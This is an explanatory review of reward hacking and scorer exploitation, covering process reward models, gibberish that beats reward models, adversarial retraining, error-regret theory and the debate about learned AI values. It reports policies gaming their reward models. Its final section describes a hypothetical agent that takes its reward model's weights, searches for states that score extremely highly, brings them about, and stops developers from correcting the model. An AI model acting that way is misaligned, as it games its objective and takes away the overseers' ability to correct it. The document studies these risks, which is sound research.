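A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, not just the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models for mathematics, two from the Skywork family and one from Qwen, under increasing pressure. All three models give scores between 0 and 1.

At the first level, the researchers edited written solutions without any optimisation and recorded the change in score. Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, lowered the average score by at most 0.04. Edits that ruined the logic had very uneven effects, as the averages for the two larger models show.

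| Edit | Qwen, 7 billion weights | Skywork, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluent writing and don't verify reasoning. That seems too strong for the Qwen model, which penalised wrong numbers heavily. But a grader whose score hardly changes when the question is removed can't be checking whether the solution answers it.

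At the second level, the researchers used the gradient to search for up to 100 tokens to add to eight flawed solutions to raise their scores. They then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions to other problems. With the smaller Skywork model, which has 1.5 billion weights, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 on the original solutions and from 0.31 to 0.92 on the new ones. With the larger Skywork model, the gains were small, at most 0.07 on the new problems. With the Qwen model, the search failed and the tokens lowered the score.

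The paper describes the resulting score landscape as having "flat, exploitable plateaus", meaning that the score stays high over a wide region around the optimised tokens, so small changes to them don't undo the effect. The phrase doesn't refer to a vanishing gradient, as in a saturated discriminator. The paper measures this effect by the volume under the score surface around the tokens. For the smaller Skywork model, the volume was 1.49 around 100 optimised tokens and 0.69 around random ones.

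Wide regions like these are a problem for remedies that flatten the score. Kim and Sim's method lowers peaks that are narrow compared with ρ, but it would leave a broad one almost intact. Their evidence comes from images rather than text, so both accounts may be right in their own setting. A wide region also isn't necessarily useful to an attacker. The Qwen model had the largest volume of the three, 1.57, but its tokens failed on new problems.

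The third level used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the language model had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

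That sentence contains no error, and the Qwen model is trained to find the first error. Its resistance to the gradient search was therefore misleading. The search added tokens to solutions that already contained mistakes, and because a solution's score is the score of its worst step, the added tokens couldn't make up for those mistakes. A model trained with reinforcement learning could avoid making mistakes by leaving out the mathematics.

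To measure how much of the gain with the Skywork model came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, then fell to 0.472 after rewording, so rewording removed 43% of the gain. The remaining 57% can't reflect much improvement in the mathematics, because hardly any answers were correct.

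### Gibberish that beats good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) asked whether reward models would give high scores to text that any reader would recognise as nonsense. The main model they targeted had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

Researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning to raise a reward model's score, but applied a fixed token substitution to its answers before scoring them. The substitution destroyed the meaning of ordinary sentences, so the search was almost entirely outside natural language. The search used no gradients from the reward model. For comparison, the researchers also scored one GPT-5 answer to each of 100 test prompts, along with strings of random tokens.

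| Response | Average score, top-ranked model | Share beating GPT-5's answer | Average score, second model | Share beating GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimised gibberish, first substitution | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised gibberish, second substitution | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

As with images, random strangeness scored low, while strangeness found by search scored far above good answers.

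Before training, text altered by the second substitution averaged −18.15, and only about 1% of it beat GPT-5's answers. Scores rose as the language model learned which patterns the reward model scored highly, so the substitution alone doesn't explain the high scores. One response to a request for a story about a girl and her dog consisted of fragments of computer code and several languages. It scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

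The effect could depend on the whole response. Zhang and colleagues shortened responses made with the first substitution and scored what remained. The first 1,792 tokens scored only about +7, well below GPT-5's average, but the full 2,048 scored over +30. Training had rewarded only complete responses, so it had not optimised the shorter versions to score well.

Ordinary training would be unlikely to reach such text, because the language model starts out writing normal sentences and developers usually add a KL penalty, which Zhang and colleagues switched off. Their experiment shows that these inputs exist and that a search using only scores can find them. It doesn't measure how often ordinary training would find them.

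### Retraining on the errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for a reward model's errors and then train it not to make them. Their method, Adv-RM, stays within text that a language model can write, and it uses a second reward model to recognise errors without human help. A language model learns by reinforcement learning to produce responses that raise

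s₁(x) − λs₂(x)

where s₁ is the target's score and s₂ the second model's. The search accepts only responses that the target rates above an ordinary answer to the same prompt. A response that both models like gains little or nothing, so the search favours responses that the target overrates in the second model's opinion.

People judged test pairs for three leading reward models and agreed that the model had scored the worse response higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs. One model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

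Ordinary overoptimisation produced far fewer bad responses than Adv-RM. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model for three times the optimal number of steps, and a gold reward model judged only 7.6% of its responses to be successful attacks, compared with 100% for Adv-RM. Many of the rest were still good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A search designed to find errors therefore makes a reward model look much worse than a normal training run does.

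To repair the reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better and an Adv-RM response marked as worse. They then retrained it from scratch, searched for errors again and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Language models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the original for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. Their best results were only slightly better, so the main benefit was that training could run longer before quality declined. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

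Using more than about 1,000 of these examples made the final language model worse, perhaps because they resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

Disagreement between reward models is a useful warning only when it is large. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and quality for ordinary responses, but a correlation of −0.70 for the responses that Adv-RM had found. Subtracting disagreement from every score would therefore mostly add noise, which supports GARDO's choice to penalise only the most suspicious tenth of pictures.

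Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, search for good answers that a reward model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high, using only one reward model. They steer a language model trained to give good answers, token by token, towards a low score, and a model trained to give bad answers towards a high score. Whenever the reward model ranks the result wrongly, they add the corrected pair to its training data. This made the reward model more robust to changes such as misspelling and repetition without making it less accurate on ordinary text. The search assumes that the first model's answers stay good and the second's stay bad under steering, which may not always be true.

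Adv-RM depends on the second reward model in a similar way. If both models overrate a response, the search is not steered towards it, and retraining leaves the error in place. The failure of a third search does not prove that no errors remain, because that search covers only what one language model can learn to write. The gibberish came from outside that range, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding it to the training data too.

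## How does the training distribution change these failures?

Developers usually judge a scorer by its average error over the training distribution, but an optimiser can exploit a single overrated input. Changing the training data can correct the score, make it smoother, or only move its errors to other inputs.

### Why a low average error guarantees little

Suppose an option that makes up 0.1% of the training distribution is worth 0, but the scorer gives it 2. The scorer gives every other option its true value, and the best of them is worth 1. The mean squared error is only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004, but an optimiser that picks the highest-scoring option will get 0 instead of 1. Testing may not reveal the problem, because a held-out set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of not containing the misscored option.

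Lukas (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, calls this error-regret mismatch and summarises a paper on when it can occur. Regret is how far the optimiser's choice falls short of the best possible one, as a share of the gap between the best and the worst. Given a limit on error and a limit on regret, a training distribution is safe if every scorer within the error limit leads to a choice within the regret limit.

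If the training distribution gives every option some probability, however small, then a strict enough error limit makes the distribution safe. In the example, if the other scores are correct, the worthless option ranks first only if its score exceeds 1. That would add more than 0.001 × 1² to the mean squared error, so an error below 0.001 rules the mistake out.

But the limit shrinks with the probability of the rarest option. If the worthless option appeared once in a million examples, the error would have to be below 0.000001. Realistic problems have many rare options, so Lukas considers such limits infeasible in practice.

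With a fixed error limit, a distribution is unsafe if some bad choice is rare enough in it. Sometimes no distribution is safe. Suppose there are 1,001 worthless options and the error limit is 0.004. They can't each make up 0.1% of the data, so at least one must be rare enough that the scorer could give it a 2 and stay within the limit. Lukas gives the example of harmful chatbot answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model's training data would contain hardly any answers like that, and there are countless other odd styles.

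A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Lukas describes a theorem about language models trained on human preferences with such a penalty. It shows that the distribution is still unsafe if, for every prompt, the original model produces some bad answer rarely enough. In the example, if all the other options score 1, the worthless option's share rises from 0.1% to 0.3% with a penalty of strength 1, to 13% with a strength of 0.2, and to 96% with a strength of 0.1.

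The paper also gives an exact test, a list of linear inequalities, for whether a distribution is safe when optimising without a penalty. Working out the inequalities requires knowing the true objective, so the test is only practical for toy problems.

These are worst-case results, because a distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad scorer fits within the error limit, even if training would almost never produce that scorer. Lukas therefore calls the results only weak evidence about current methods. They show that low error can't rule out exploitation. The evidence that exploitation does happen comes from the experiments with images, robots and reward models.

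Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a bound that separates the scorer's error from the coverage of its data. With a KL penalty of strength β, the loss compared with optimising the true objective is at most

CV / (2β)

Here V is the variance of the scorer's error on the labelled data. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio, over all outputs, of how often an optimised model produces an output to how often the labelled data contain it.

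In the example, the error variance V is about 0.004, but C is about 1,000 for a model that almost always produces the worthless option. If that option made up half of the labelled data, C would be about 2, and the same mistake would raise V to 1, which would be easy to notice.

In the worst case, no learning algorithm can avoid the dependence on coverage. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every algorithm there is a true objective on which its loss is of order √(Cε), where ε is the average squared error. In the example, this is √(1,000 × 0.004) = 2, the same order of magnitude as the actual loss.

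### Labelling the inputs an optimiser would reach

Collecting more ordinary data is an inefficient way to find rare errors. Suppose a scorer overrates 1,000 different bad outputs, and a language model produces each of them once in a million samples on average. After people have labelled a million of the model's outputs, about 37% of those bad outputs will still be unlabelled.

Dandapanthula and colleagues instead choose outputs that the model might produce after optimisation. Their method, envelope sampling, covers every scorer within a set distance of the current one, and the model that would result from optimising against each. It weights each output by the highest probability that any of those models assigns to it. In practice, developers can optimise the model against the current scorer, sample outputs from the optimised model, and discard some of the more common ones so that rare outputs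 make up a larger share.

In the researchers' simplified theory, about 20,000 labels chosen this way are enough to find all 1,000 bad outputs with 95% probability. This assumes that optimisation is strong and that the true objective is close to the current scorer, which developers usually can't check. In tests on writing clinical notes and on a task designed to reward flattery, correcting the scorer with labels on envelope samples reduced exploitation, while labels on the original model's outputs left it in place.

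New labels correct the score's values at the labelled points but constrain its slope only indirectly. This may be why retraining a world model on the planner's own trajectories made its predictions more accurate on PushT without raising the success rate.

### Which bad examples the scorer learns from

A discriminator learns from two sets of examples instead of measured values. The best possible discriminator returns

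D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + n(x))

where p(x) is how common x is among the real examples and n(x) how common it is among the negative ones. If an image is nine times as common among the real examples, its score is 0.9. For an image that appears in neither set, the formula gives 0/0, so the training objective allows any score.

The choice of negatives determines what the discriminator has to learn. If the negatives are all random noise, it can recognise photographs by checking whether neighbouring pixels are similar, so a smooth grey blob would pass as a photograph. An older method, noise-contrastive estimation, uses a fixed source of negatives. Lamb (2021) explains in *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* that this method works well only if the negatives already closely resemble the real data, which random noise has almost no chance of doing.

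GANs train the discriminator with the generator's images as negative examples, so the negatives become more realistic as the generator improves. Energy-based models, which turn a score into a probability for every possible input, draw their negatives from the model itself. Each training step raises the scores of real examples and lowers the scores of inputs to which the model currently assigns high probability.

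In principle, this finds overrated inputs anywhere. But sampling from such a model is difficult, and Lamb notes that a common shortcut is to run short random searches from real examples. Those searches are likely to miss overrated inputs far from the data. Conservative Objective Models have a similar limitation, because they lower scores only at inputs reached by a few steps of gradient ascent.

Training on negative examples lowers the score where those examples lie, which can move the region where the scoring function fails without making that region smaller. An example can also resemble a negative without being low quality. A discriminator trained on known proteins, for instance, could mistake a novel protein for a negative even if it works better than any known one.

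### Noise that gives the data an overlap

Arjovsky and Bottou proved that their remedy for flat discriminators, adding noise to both real and generated images, restores a useful gradient.

In one dimension, suppose the only real image is at x = 0 and the only generated image is at x = 4. After adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to both, the best discriminator is

D(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(4(x − 2)/σ²))

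Its gradient at x = 4 points towards the real image, but the size depends on the noise.

| Noise σ | Score of the generated image | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.059 |

With too little noise, the two sets hardly overlap and the discriminator remains almost flat. With too much, it can barely tell them apart.

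With many images, the gradient pulls each generated image towards the real ones, especially nearby ones, and pushes it away from other generated images. The two effects cancel where an image is equally likely to be real or generated.

Arjovsky and Bottou warn that the generator's images need noise when updating the generator as well as when training the discriminator. Images without noise lie on a thin surface that noisy images almost never hit exactly, so the discriminator's errors on that surface don't raise its training loss. A generator trained without noise could exploit those errors. Developers can gradually reduce the noise as the distributions of real and generated images move closer together.

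Classifiers that guide diffusion models also train on photographs with different amounts of noise, and they take the noise level as an extra input. At each step of generation, the diffusion model uses the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the desired class to adjust the picture. The early pictures are mostly noise, so they would be out of distribution for an ordinary classifier. Training on noisy photographs brings the classifier's training distribution much closer to the pictures it scores during generation.

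Limiting a discriminator's slope directly can have a similar smoothing effect, and Lamb describes two ways to do this. A gradient penalty discourages steep slopes only at the inputs where developers apply it, usually near the data or between real and generated images. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch its input, which limits the slope everywhere.

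Limiting a scorer's slope doesn't make its scores correct. In the one-dimensional example, the scorer s(x) = x never has a slope greater than 1, but the optimiser still moves from the best input to worthless ones.

### Training for low confidence far away

Hein and colleagues trained a classifier to be unsure about noise images, but a search could still find similar noise that it classified with high confidence. Their stronger method runs such a search during training. For each noise image, it uses 40 steps of gradient ascent to search for the most confidently classified image within 0.3 per pixel, then updates the weights to lower the confidence on that image.

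The table shows the average confidence of three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. In the last two rows, the researchers used the gradient to alter the images. For the noise images, they took 200 gradient steps, far more than in training.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
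| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise after a search for high confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs altered to fool the classifier | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

Including the search in training flattened the score throughout the neighbourhood of each noise image without making the classifier less accurate on photographs. It even lowered the classifier's confidence on altered photographs, which were not used in training. However, neither method affected the results on photographs of unfamiliar objects, so using noise images as negatives hardly changed the score near the real data.

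The method also failed to prevent high confidence on inputs very far from the training data. After training with it, multiplying a noise image's pixel values by a median factor of 45 made the CIFAR-10 classifier 99.9% confident, compared with a factor of 8 after ordinary training. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the median factor was 9.9 with either kind of training. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change to the network's architecture could solve the problem.

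Rashid and colleagues added a class for "none of these". Its logit is a weighted sum of the squares of the values in the last hidden layer, with only positive weights, whereas an ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the values themselves.

Far out along a ray, the hidden values of a ReLU network grow in proportion to the distance t, so an ordinary logit might be 5t and the new one 0.1t² − 10. The new logit is larger once t exceeds about 52, and the gap keeps growing. Along almost every ray, the new class provably ends up with the largest logit.

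With a threshold that accepted 95% of real images, the method rejected every random input scaled up by a factor of 10,000, on all five datasets. An ordinary "none" class, trained on the same 300,000 unrelated images but without the squares, gave very uneven results.

The squares made little difference for unfamiliar images of normal size. Among classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the standard network wrongly accepted 51% of these images, compared with 5.7% for the one with an ordinary "none" class and 6.0% for the squared version. The architecture fixed the score far from the training data, but most of the improvement closer to it came from training on unrelated images.

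An optimiser benefits only if it uses the right output. At t = 100 in the example, the logit 5t still has a slope of 5, so climbing it keeps moving the input away from the data. The logarithm of the class's probability has a slope of about 5 − 20 = −15, so climbing that leads back towards the data. The low probability there comes from the design rather than from measurement, so it would hold back the search even if better inputs existed further out.

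### Adversarial training

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret's 2021 result that an ordinary classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The paper therefore uses an adversarially trained classifier to guide image generation.

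Adversarial training looks for the weights w that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ max loss(s(xᵢ + δ; w), yᵢ)

where the maximum is over all changes δ within a set limit. For each training input, the algorithm takes a few steps along the gradient of the loss to find a harmful change, then updates the weights to reduce the loss there. A steep slope in an irrelevant direction now costs something, because the inner search will use it.

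If the score is x₁ + 0.3x₂ and x₂ is always 0 in the data, changing each input by up to r can move the score by as much as 1.3r. Setting the weight on x₂ to 0 lowers this maximum to r without affecting accuracy on the data. If r is too large, training also shrinks the weight on x₁, which is the excessive robustness described earlier.

The training distribution mainly affects how smooth the score is near the training inputs, which in turn affects the direction of the gradient. This fits the finding that robust networks are less sensitive to changes off the data manifold. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the recognisable gradients of robust classifiers weaken privacy by helping attackers reconstruct what a model has learned about its training data.

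The benefit also extends to models that compare pictures with text. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) optimised images to match a robust CLIP model's internal representation of a picture. The resulting images varied with the random starting point, and some were mirrored, but they kept the original picture's content.

A scorer may disagree with people about what an image shows even when the image is recognisable. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for pictures that pairs of robust classifiers disagreed about. They used four leading classifiers trained to withstand changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, about 1.6% of the range. A black-box search adjusted 130 numbers that control a GAN until one classifier gave a high probability to, say, "lion" and the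 other to "race car". Searching through a GAN kept the pictures recognisable, whereas earlier work that set robust classifiers against each other by adjusting pixels directly often produced images that people couldn't recognise.

Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a share of the 1,008 pictures. Each classifier's label matched an individual participant's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

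The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem, because the average over the four had to be 50%. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them was right whichever label a person chose. It is more informative that none of the four did clearly better than the others, and that the search found so many pictures on which people agreed and a robust classifier was wrong.

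A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not involved in the search. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust classifiers partly match human judgement, but a search can find inputs where the two differ.

The protection is incomplete even within the distance used in training. The most robust of the four classifiers classified 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 62.3% after an attack within that distance. The method also relies on the correct answer staying the same within that distance, which is reasonable for a tiny change to a photograph, but changing one amino acid can stop a protein from working.

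### Searching, labelling and retraining in rounds

Further from the training data, correcting the scorer requires new labels. Developers can optimise against the scorer, label the inputs that the search finds with their true values, retrain the scorer on them, and repeat. Retraining corrects the scores along the path the optimiser takes.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four such rounds on a language model with 410 million weights. In each round, the current model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a much larger "gold" reward model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model against it.

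In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence from the original model passed about 200, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence. Most of the improvement came within the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every variant.

Training each reward model on the pooled choices from all rounds worked best, possibly because this gave it more data. Reward models trained only on the latest choices also did much better than the first one, even though they had no more data than it did, so choosing the right inputs to label helped too.

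The results also depended on which language model each round started from, and returning to the original model was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the model couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Correcting the scorer doesn't automatically undo what a generative model has learned from the scorer's errors.

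The argument for repeated rounds of labelling and retraining is that a scorer only has to withstand the search developers apply before the next batch of labels, rather than be right everywhere. A fragile scorer needs more frequent labelling, but the final system can still be good. If larger models learn more from each label, they may even need fewer labels as they improve. The Adv-RM experiments support the argument, since two rounds of retraining were enough to stop the particular search used there from succeeding.

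Critics reply that every retrained scorer has new errors, and finding them could take far too many labels. In every round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the distributions of the learned and gold scores moved apart again once the language model had drifted far enough. Image classifiers also remain open to attack after years of work on explicit adversarial training, so there is little reason to expect occasional human labels to do better.

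How much it helps to label the inputs that optimisation finds and retrain on them depends on whether the scorer's errors have a common cause. For the linear score x₁ + 0.3x₂, gradient ascent might reach the input (10, 3), which scores 10.9 but has a true value of 10. Retraining on that one label while still fitting the old data brings the weight on x₂ to 0, which removes the error everywhere. If a scorer instead has 1,000 unrelated peaks, each label may remove only one of them. Real networks probably have errors of both kinds, and four rounds with small models can't show how the number of labels needed grows in larger ones.

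Developers can also search for errors deliberately instead of waiting for ordinary optimisation to find them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) does this for learned simulators, a kind of world model, by training a policy whose reward is the simulator's prediction error. This reward leads the policy to situations the data cover poorly, and collecting real data there improves the worst-case guarantee. A robot can measure such errors automatically by comparing the prediction with what happens next.

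For text and images, the labels usually come from people or from another model. The gold model in Wolf and colleagues' experiment was correct by definition, but human labellers get tired, disagree and can be fooled by a confident wrong answer. If labellers prefer the bad answers that the scorer rates highly, each new round of labels will confirm the error.

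## What does the "most face-like image" say about AI systems with learned values?

The scorers described so far rate pictures, proteins, plans or answers. A future AI system might act on a much broader learned measure of how good the resulting state of the world would be for people. Researchers disagree about whether small errors in such a measure would be tolerable or disastrous, and in 2022 they began using human faces as an example in this debate.

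### Learning faces and learning values

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably lead to catastrophe. One concerns the claim that human value is fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had argued that leaving one component out of a description of human values could ruin the result. For example, an AI system whose values lacked boredom might fill the future with repetitions of a single perfect moment.

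Grace replies that this only shows what happens when a component is set to zero. A face without a nose doesn't look human either, but networks trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. She points to a website of artificial faces, nearly all of which look normal, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a network that learns from many examples is unlikely to make that mistake.

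Grace uses d for the distance between the values developers train for and the values the AI system learns. She expects d to be small and to shrink with more data. She also argues that d needn't be zero, because people's values differ from one another, and a future controlled by a system within the human range would be no worse on average than one controlled by other people. The serious exception she names is that training might accidentally produce a system with quite different goals that pretends to share its developers' values, in which case d could be arbitrarily large.

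Whether d is small depends on how one measures it. One measure compares the two sets of values on typical situations. Another compares the worlds ranked highest under each set of values, and takes how much worse the AI system's top-ranked world is by human standards. In the one-dimensional example, the scorer's average error on the data is zero. But if the search can reach x = 2.9, the highest-scoring input is worth −0.9 and the best input is worth 1, so the distance is 1.9 by the second measure. Even two people's values might be far apart by that measure.

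### Sampling faces or maximising a score

Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, replied to Grace that the image a model rates as most face-like doesn't look human. He had in mind something like the DeepDream pictures.

Defenders of Grace's analogy objected that face generators turn random numbers into a picture rather than searching for the picture with the highest score. Setting all the random numbers to zero, their most probable value, produces the generator's most central face. With StyleGAN2, a well-known face generator, that face looks ordinary.

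That face comes from the most probable random numbers, but a face scorer might rate another picture higher. Suppose a scorer gives 999,999 normal faces a score of 1 and one distorted picture a score of 2. A random pick gets the distorted picture one time in a million, while picking the highest score gets it every time.

Soares's supporters argued that the second case is the relevant one, because a learned value function is meant to be used to find outcomes that score highly. They compared this to writing a very good essay, which requires reliably recognising a good essay as well as being able to produce typical ones. The most probable essay under a language model wouldn't help, because it might be one word long. The equivalent of a face generator would be a network that produces typical states of the world, not one that ranks them.

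The analogy still supports the narrower claim that learned models of complicated things don't omit essential parts. This was Grace's main point, and the faces are good evidence for it. Critics answer that nobody doubted a superhuman AI system would understand human values, and that the difficulty is making it act on them. Others in the discussion said that before deep learning, people did worry that AI would become dangerous before it could learn such values accurately.

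Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that Grace's objections either have answers in existing work or disappear with slight changes to the original argument.

A planner could also combine a generator with a scorer, as in classifier-guided diffusion. The generator would propose plausible futures and the scorer would favour the good ones. This keeps the search realistic but, as described earlier, also steers it towards typical results. Critics add that most futures worth having would look strange to us today. Defenders reply that a planner could retrain its generative model on its own results, gradually widening the range of futures it can propose.

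### Rare errors and high stakes

Even a system that only samples and has a low average error can be unsafe if one bad sample does enough damage. A face generator that fails once in a million pictures is excellent, because the user can delete the bad picture and the developers can train the generator not to repeat it. But an AI system that makes a million decisions a day and gets one in a billion irreversibly wrong has a 97% chance of making at least one such error within ten years, if the errors are independent.

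Errors this rare are also hard to find by testing. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on errors that optimisation exposes in neural networks, describes an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no mistakes on 10 million test points, so its error rate was very probably below 3 in 10 million. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid that lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one along most of its axes. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres themselves, and these were ordinary members of the training distribution.

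Faces are also easier to check, because people can judge them almost perfectly by looking. The results of a plan can look good without being good. For example, if the task is to keep a diamond safe in a room, the diamond could appear to still be there in many ways after it has gone. Human checks could therefore miss many bad plans, even if they catch nearly every bad face.

### Should an agent aim for high grades?

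Some of these dangers may come from a particular design, which its critics call grader optimisation. An actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor's only aim is to find the plan with the highest grade. Suppose developers want diamonds and build a grader to predict how many diamonds a plan will produce. Because the actor aims only for a high prediction, a plan that misleads the grader is as good to it as a plan that produces diamonds.

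A more careful grader would help only up to a point. With ten possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ plans. Even if the graders were people who could study each plan for 5,000 years, some plans might confuse or manipulate them into giving an enormous score. The graders could spend most of that time making themselves harder to manipulate, and refuse to grade any plan they considered unsafe to read. Critics of the design answer that the procedure would still have to be right about every plan the actor might find.

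They propose building an agent that values diamonds directly. They define a value as an influence on decisions that is active in certain situations, such as a tendency to change a plan whenever a small change would yield more diamonds. The agent uses its values to choose a few plans to think about, instead of searching all possible plans for the one with the highest grade. They compare this to a mother who raises her child to care about working hard. The child gains nothing by deceiving her, but would if the child cared about her opinion of how hard the child works.

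Such values wouldn't need to be right in every situation. A man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive, can recognise the problem, stay away from the house and try to change. By contrast, if a grader badly overrates even one plan, an actor that searches hard enough will choose that plan.

Other researchers reply that the same errors can occur in the values themselves. Developers might accidentally reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, and the agent might come to value the pictures. Or they might reward it for making pretty, transparent rocks, and it might eventually cover the universe with quartz. The mother's child might learn to value hard courses instead of learning, enrol in harder and harder ones and get worse and worse grades. Considering only three plans isn't enough to prevent this, because the agent may have chosen those three for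 the wrong reasons.

The boundary between errors in grading and errors in values can also be unclear. An agent that values diamonds may look for ways to make them more cheaply and find a process that adds impurities. It then has to decide how impure a diamond can be and still count as a diamond. With thousands of factories, even a saving of 0.001% would matter, so the agent will keep looking for savings that test the limits of its concept of a diamond, much as an actor tests a grader.

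The proposal's supporters answer that an agent that values diamonds may come across a plan that would fool it, but has a reason to avoid such plans, whereas a grader-optimiser has a reason to look for them. Grader optimisation also requires both that the actor aims at the grade and that the grader withstands everything the actor can think of, while an agent with direct values only needs the right values.

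This is a good reason not to make the grade the goal, but it doesn't show that direct values would be safe. An agent protects its concepts only from what it regards as mistakes. If it values transparent rocks, it will avoid being fooled about whether a rock is transparent, but it will still produce quartz. Whether one source of error is better than two depends on how large the errors are.

Human behaviour gives some evidence about agents that consider only a few plans. Most people never search through all their possible plans, yet people still fall for scams and join destructive cults. A highly capable AI system might search as much as a whole society does, and so come across many more harmful ideas than one person would. One supporter of direct values accepted that dangerous thoughts may be more common than he had assumed, but said that searching for the highest-graded plan would make the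 problem far worse.

Another proposed remedy is for the agent to choose each option with a probability that rises with its estimated value, rather than always taking the top-rated one. However, an agent using the softmax rule still chooses an option rated 10 points above its only rival 99.995% of the time. The rule helps when ratings are close, but not when the agent greatly overrates a bad option.

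Grace doubts that developers will want to build strict maximisers. A system could pursue a goal using a large collection of learned reactions, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", without looking for new routes to the goal. It could tidy a house reliably and have no tendency to take over anything. If strict maximisers often have bad side effects, customers have a reason to prefer systems like this. It is an open question how strong that reason is compared with the commercial value of good planning.

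### An agent that searches its own reward model

Developers can correct a reward model by labelling the inputs that optimisation finds and retraining on them, but only if they see the bad behaviour before it does lasting damage. An agent that plans ahead might prevent them from seeing it in time.

Suppose that people can judge outcomes perfectly but only at great expense, so developers train a reward model on their judgements and train an agent to raise its score. The agent has learned exactly what they intended and has no hidden goal of its own. It also has a world model, which lets it form plans it has never tried. It could then proceed as follows:

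1. Get access to the reward model's weights.
2. Use gradient ascent to find states of the world that the reward model scores extremely highly.
3. Use the world model to find actions that lead to one of those states.
4. Carry them out.

The high-scoring states might resemble good ones no more than a DeepDream picture resembles a dog. The agent does all its trial and error inside its models, so the developers can't label a bad state until the agent has brought it about. The agent might also predict that the developers would correct the reward model, and stop them because a corrected model would give it a lower score.

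Any planner that predicts the reward model's scores well enough could reach similar states without following these exact steps. Robots that plan through learned world models already show a simple version of the problem, since their search can move from a plan that works to one that works only in the model. But in those experiments, the worst result was a failed task in a simulator.

Developers could penalise the agent for reaching states unlike any in the training data. Recognising that a state is unfamiliar should be easier than judging how good it is, though the agent could also search for errors in the system that detects unfamiliar states. The penalty would also discourage good changes. For example, it would give the agent a reason to stop people from settling in space.

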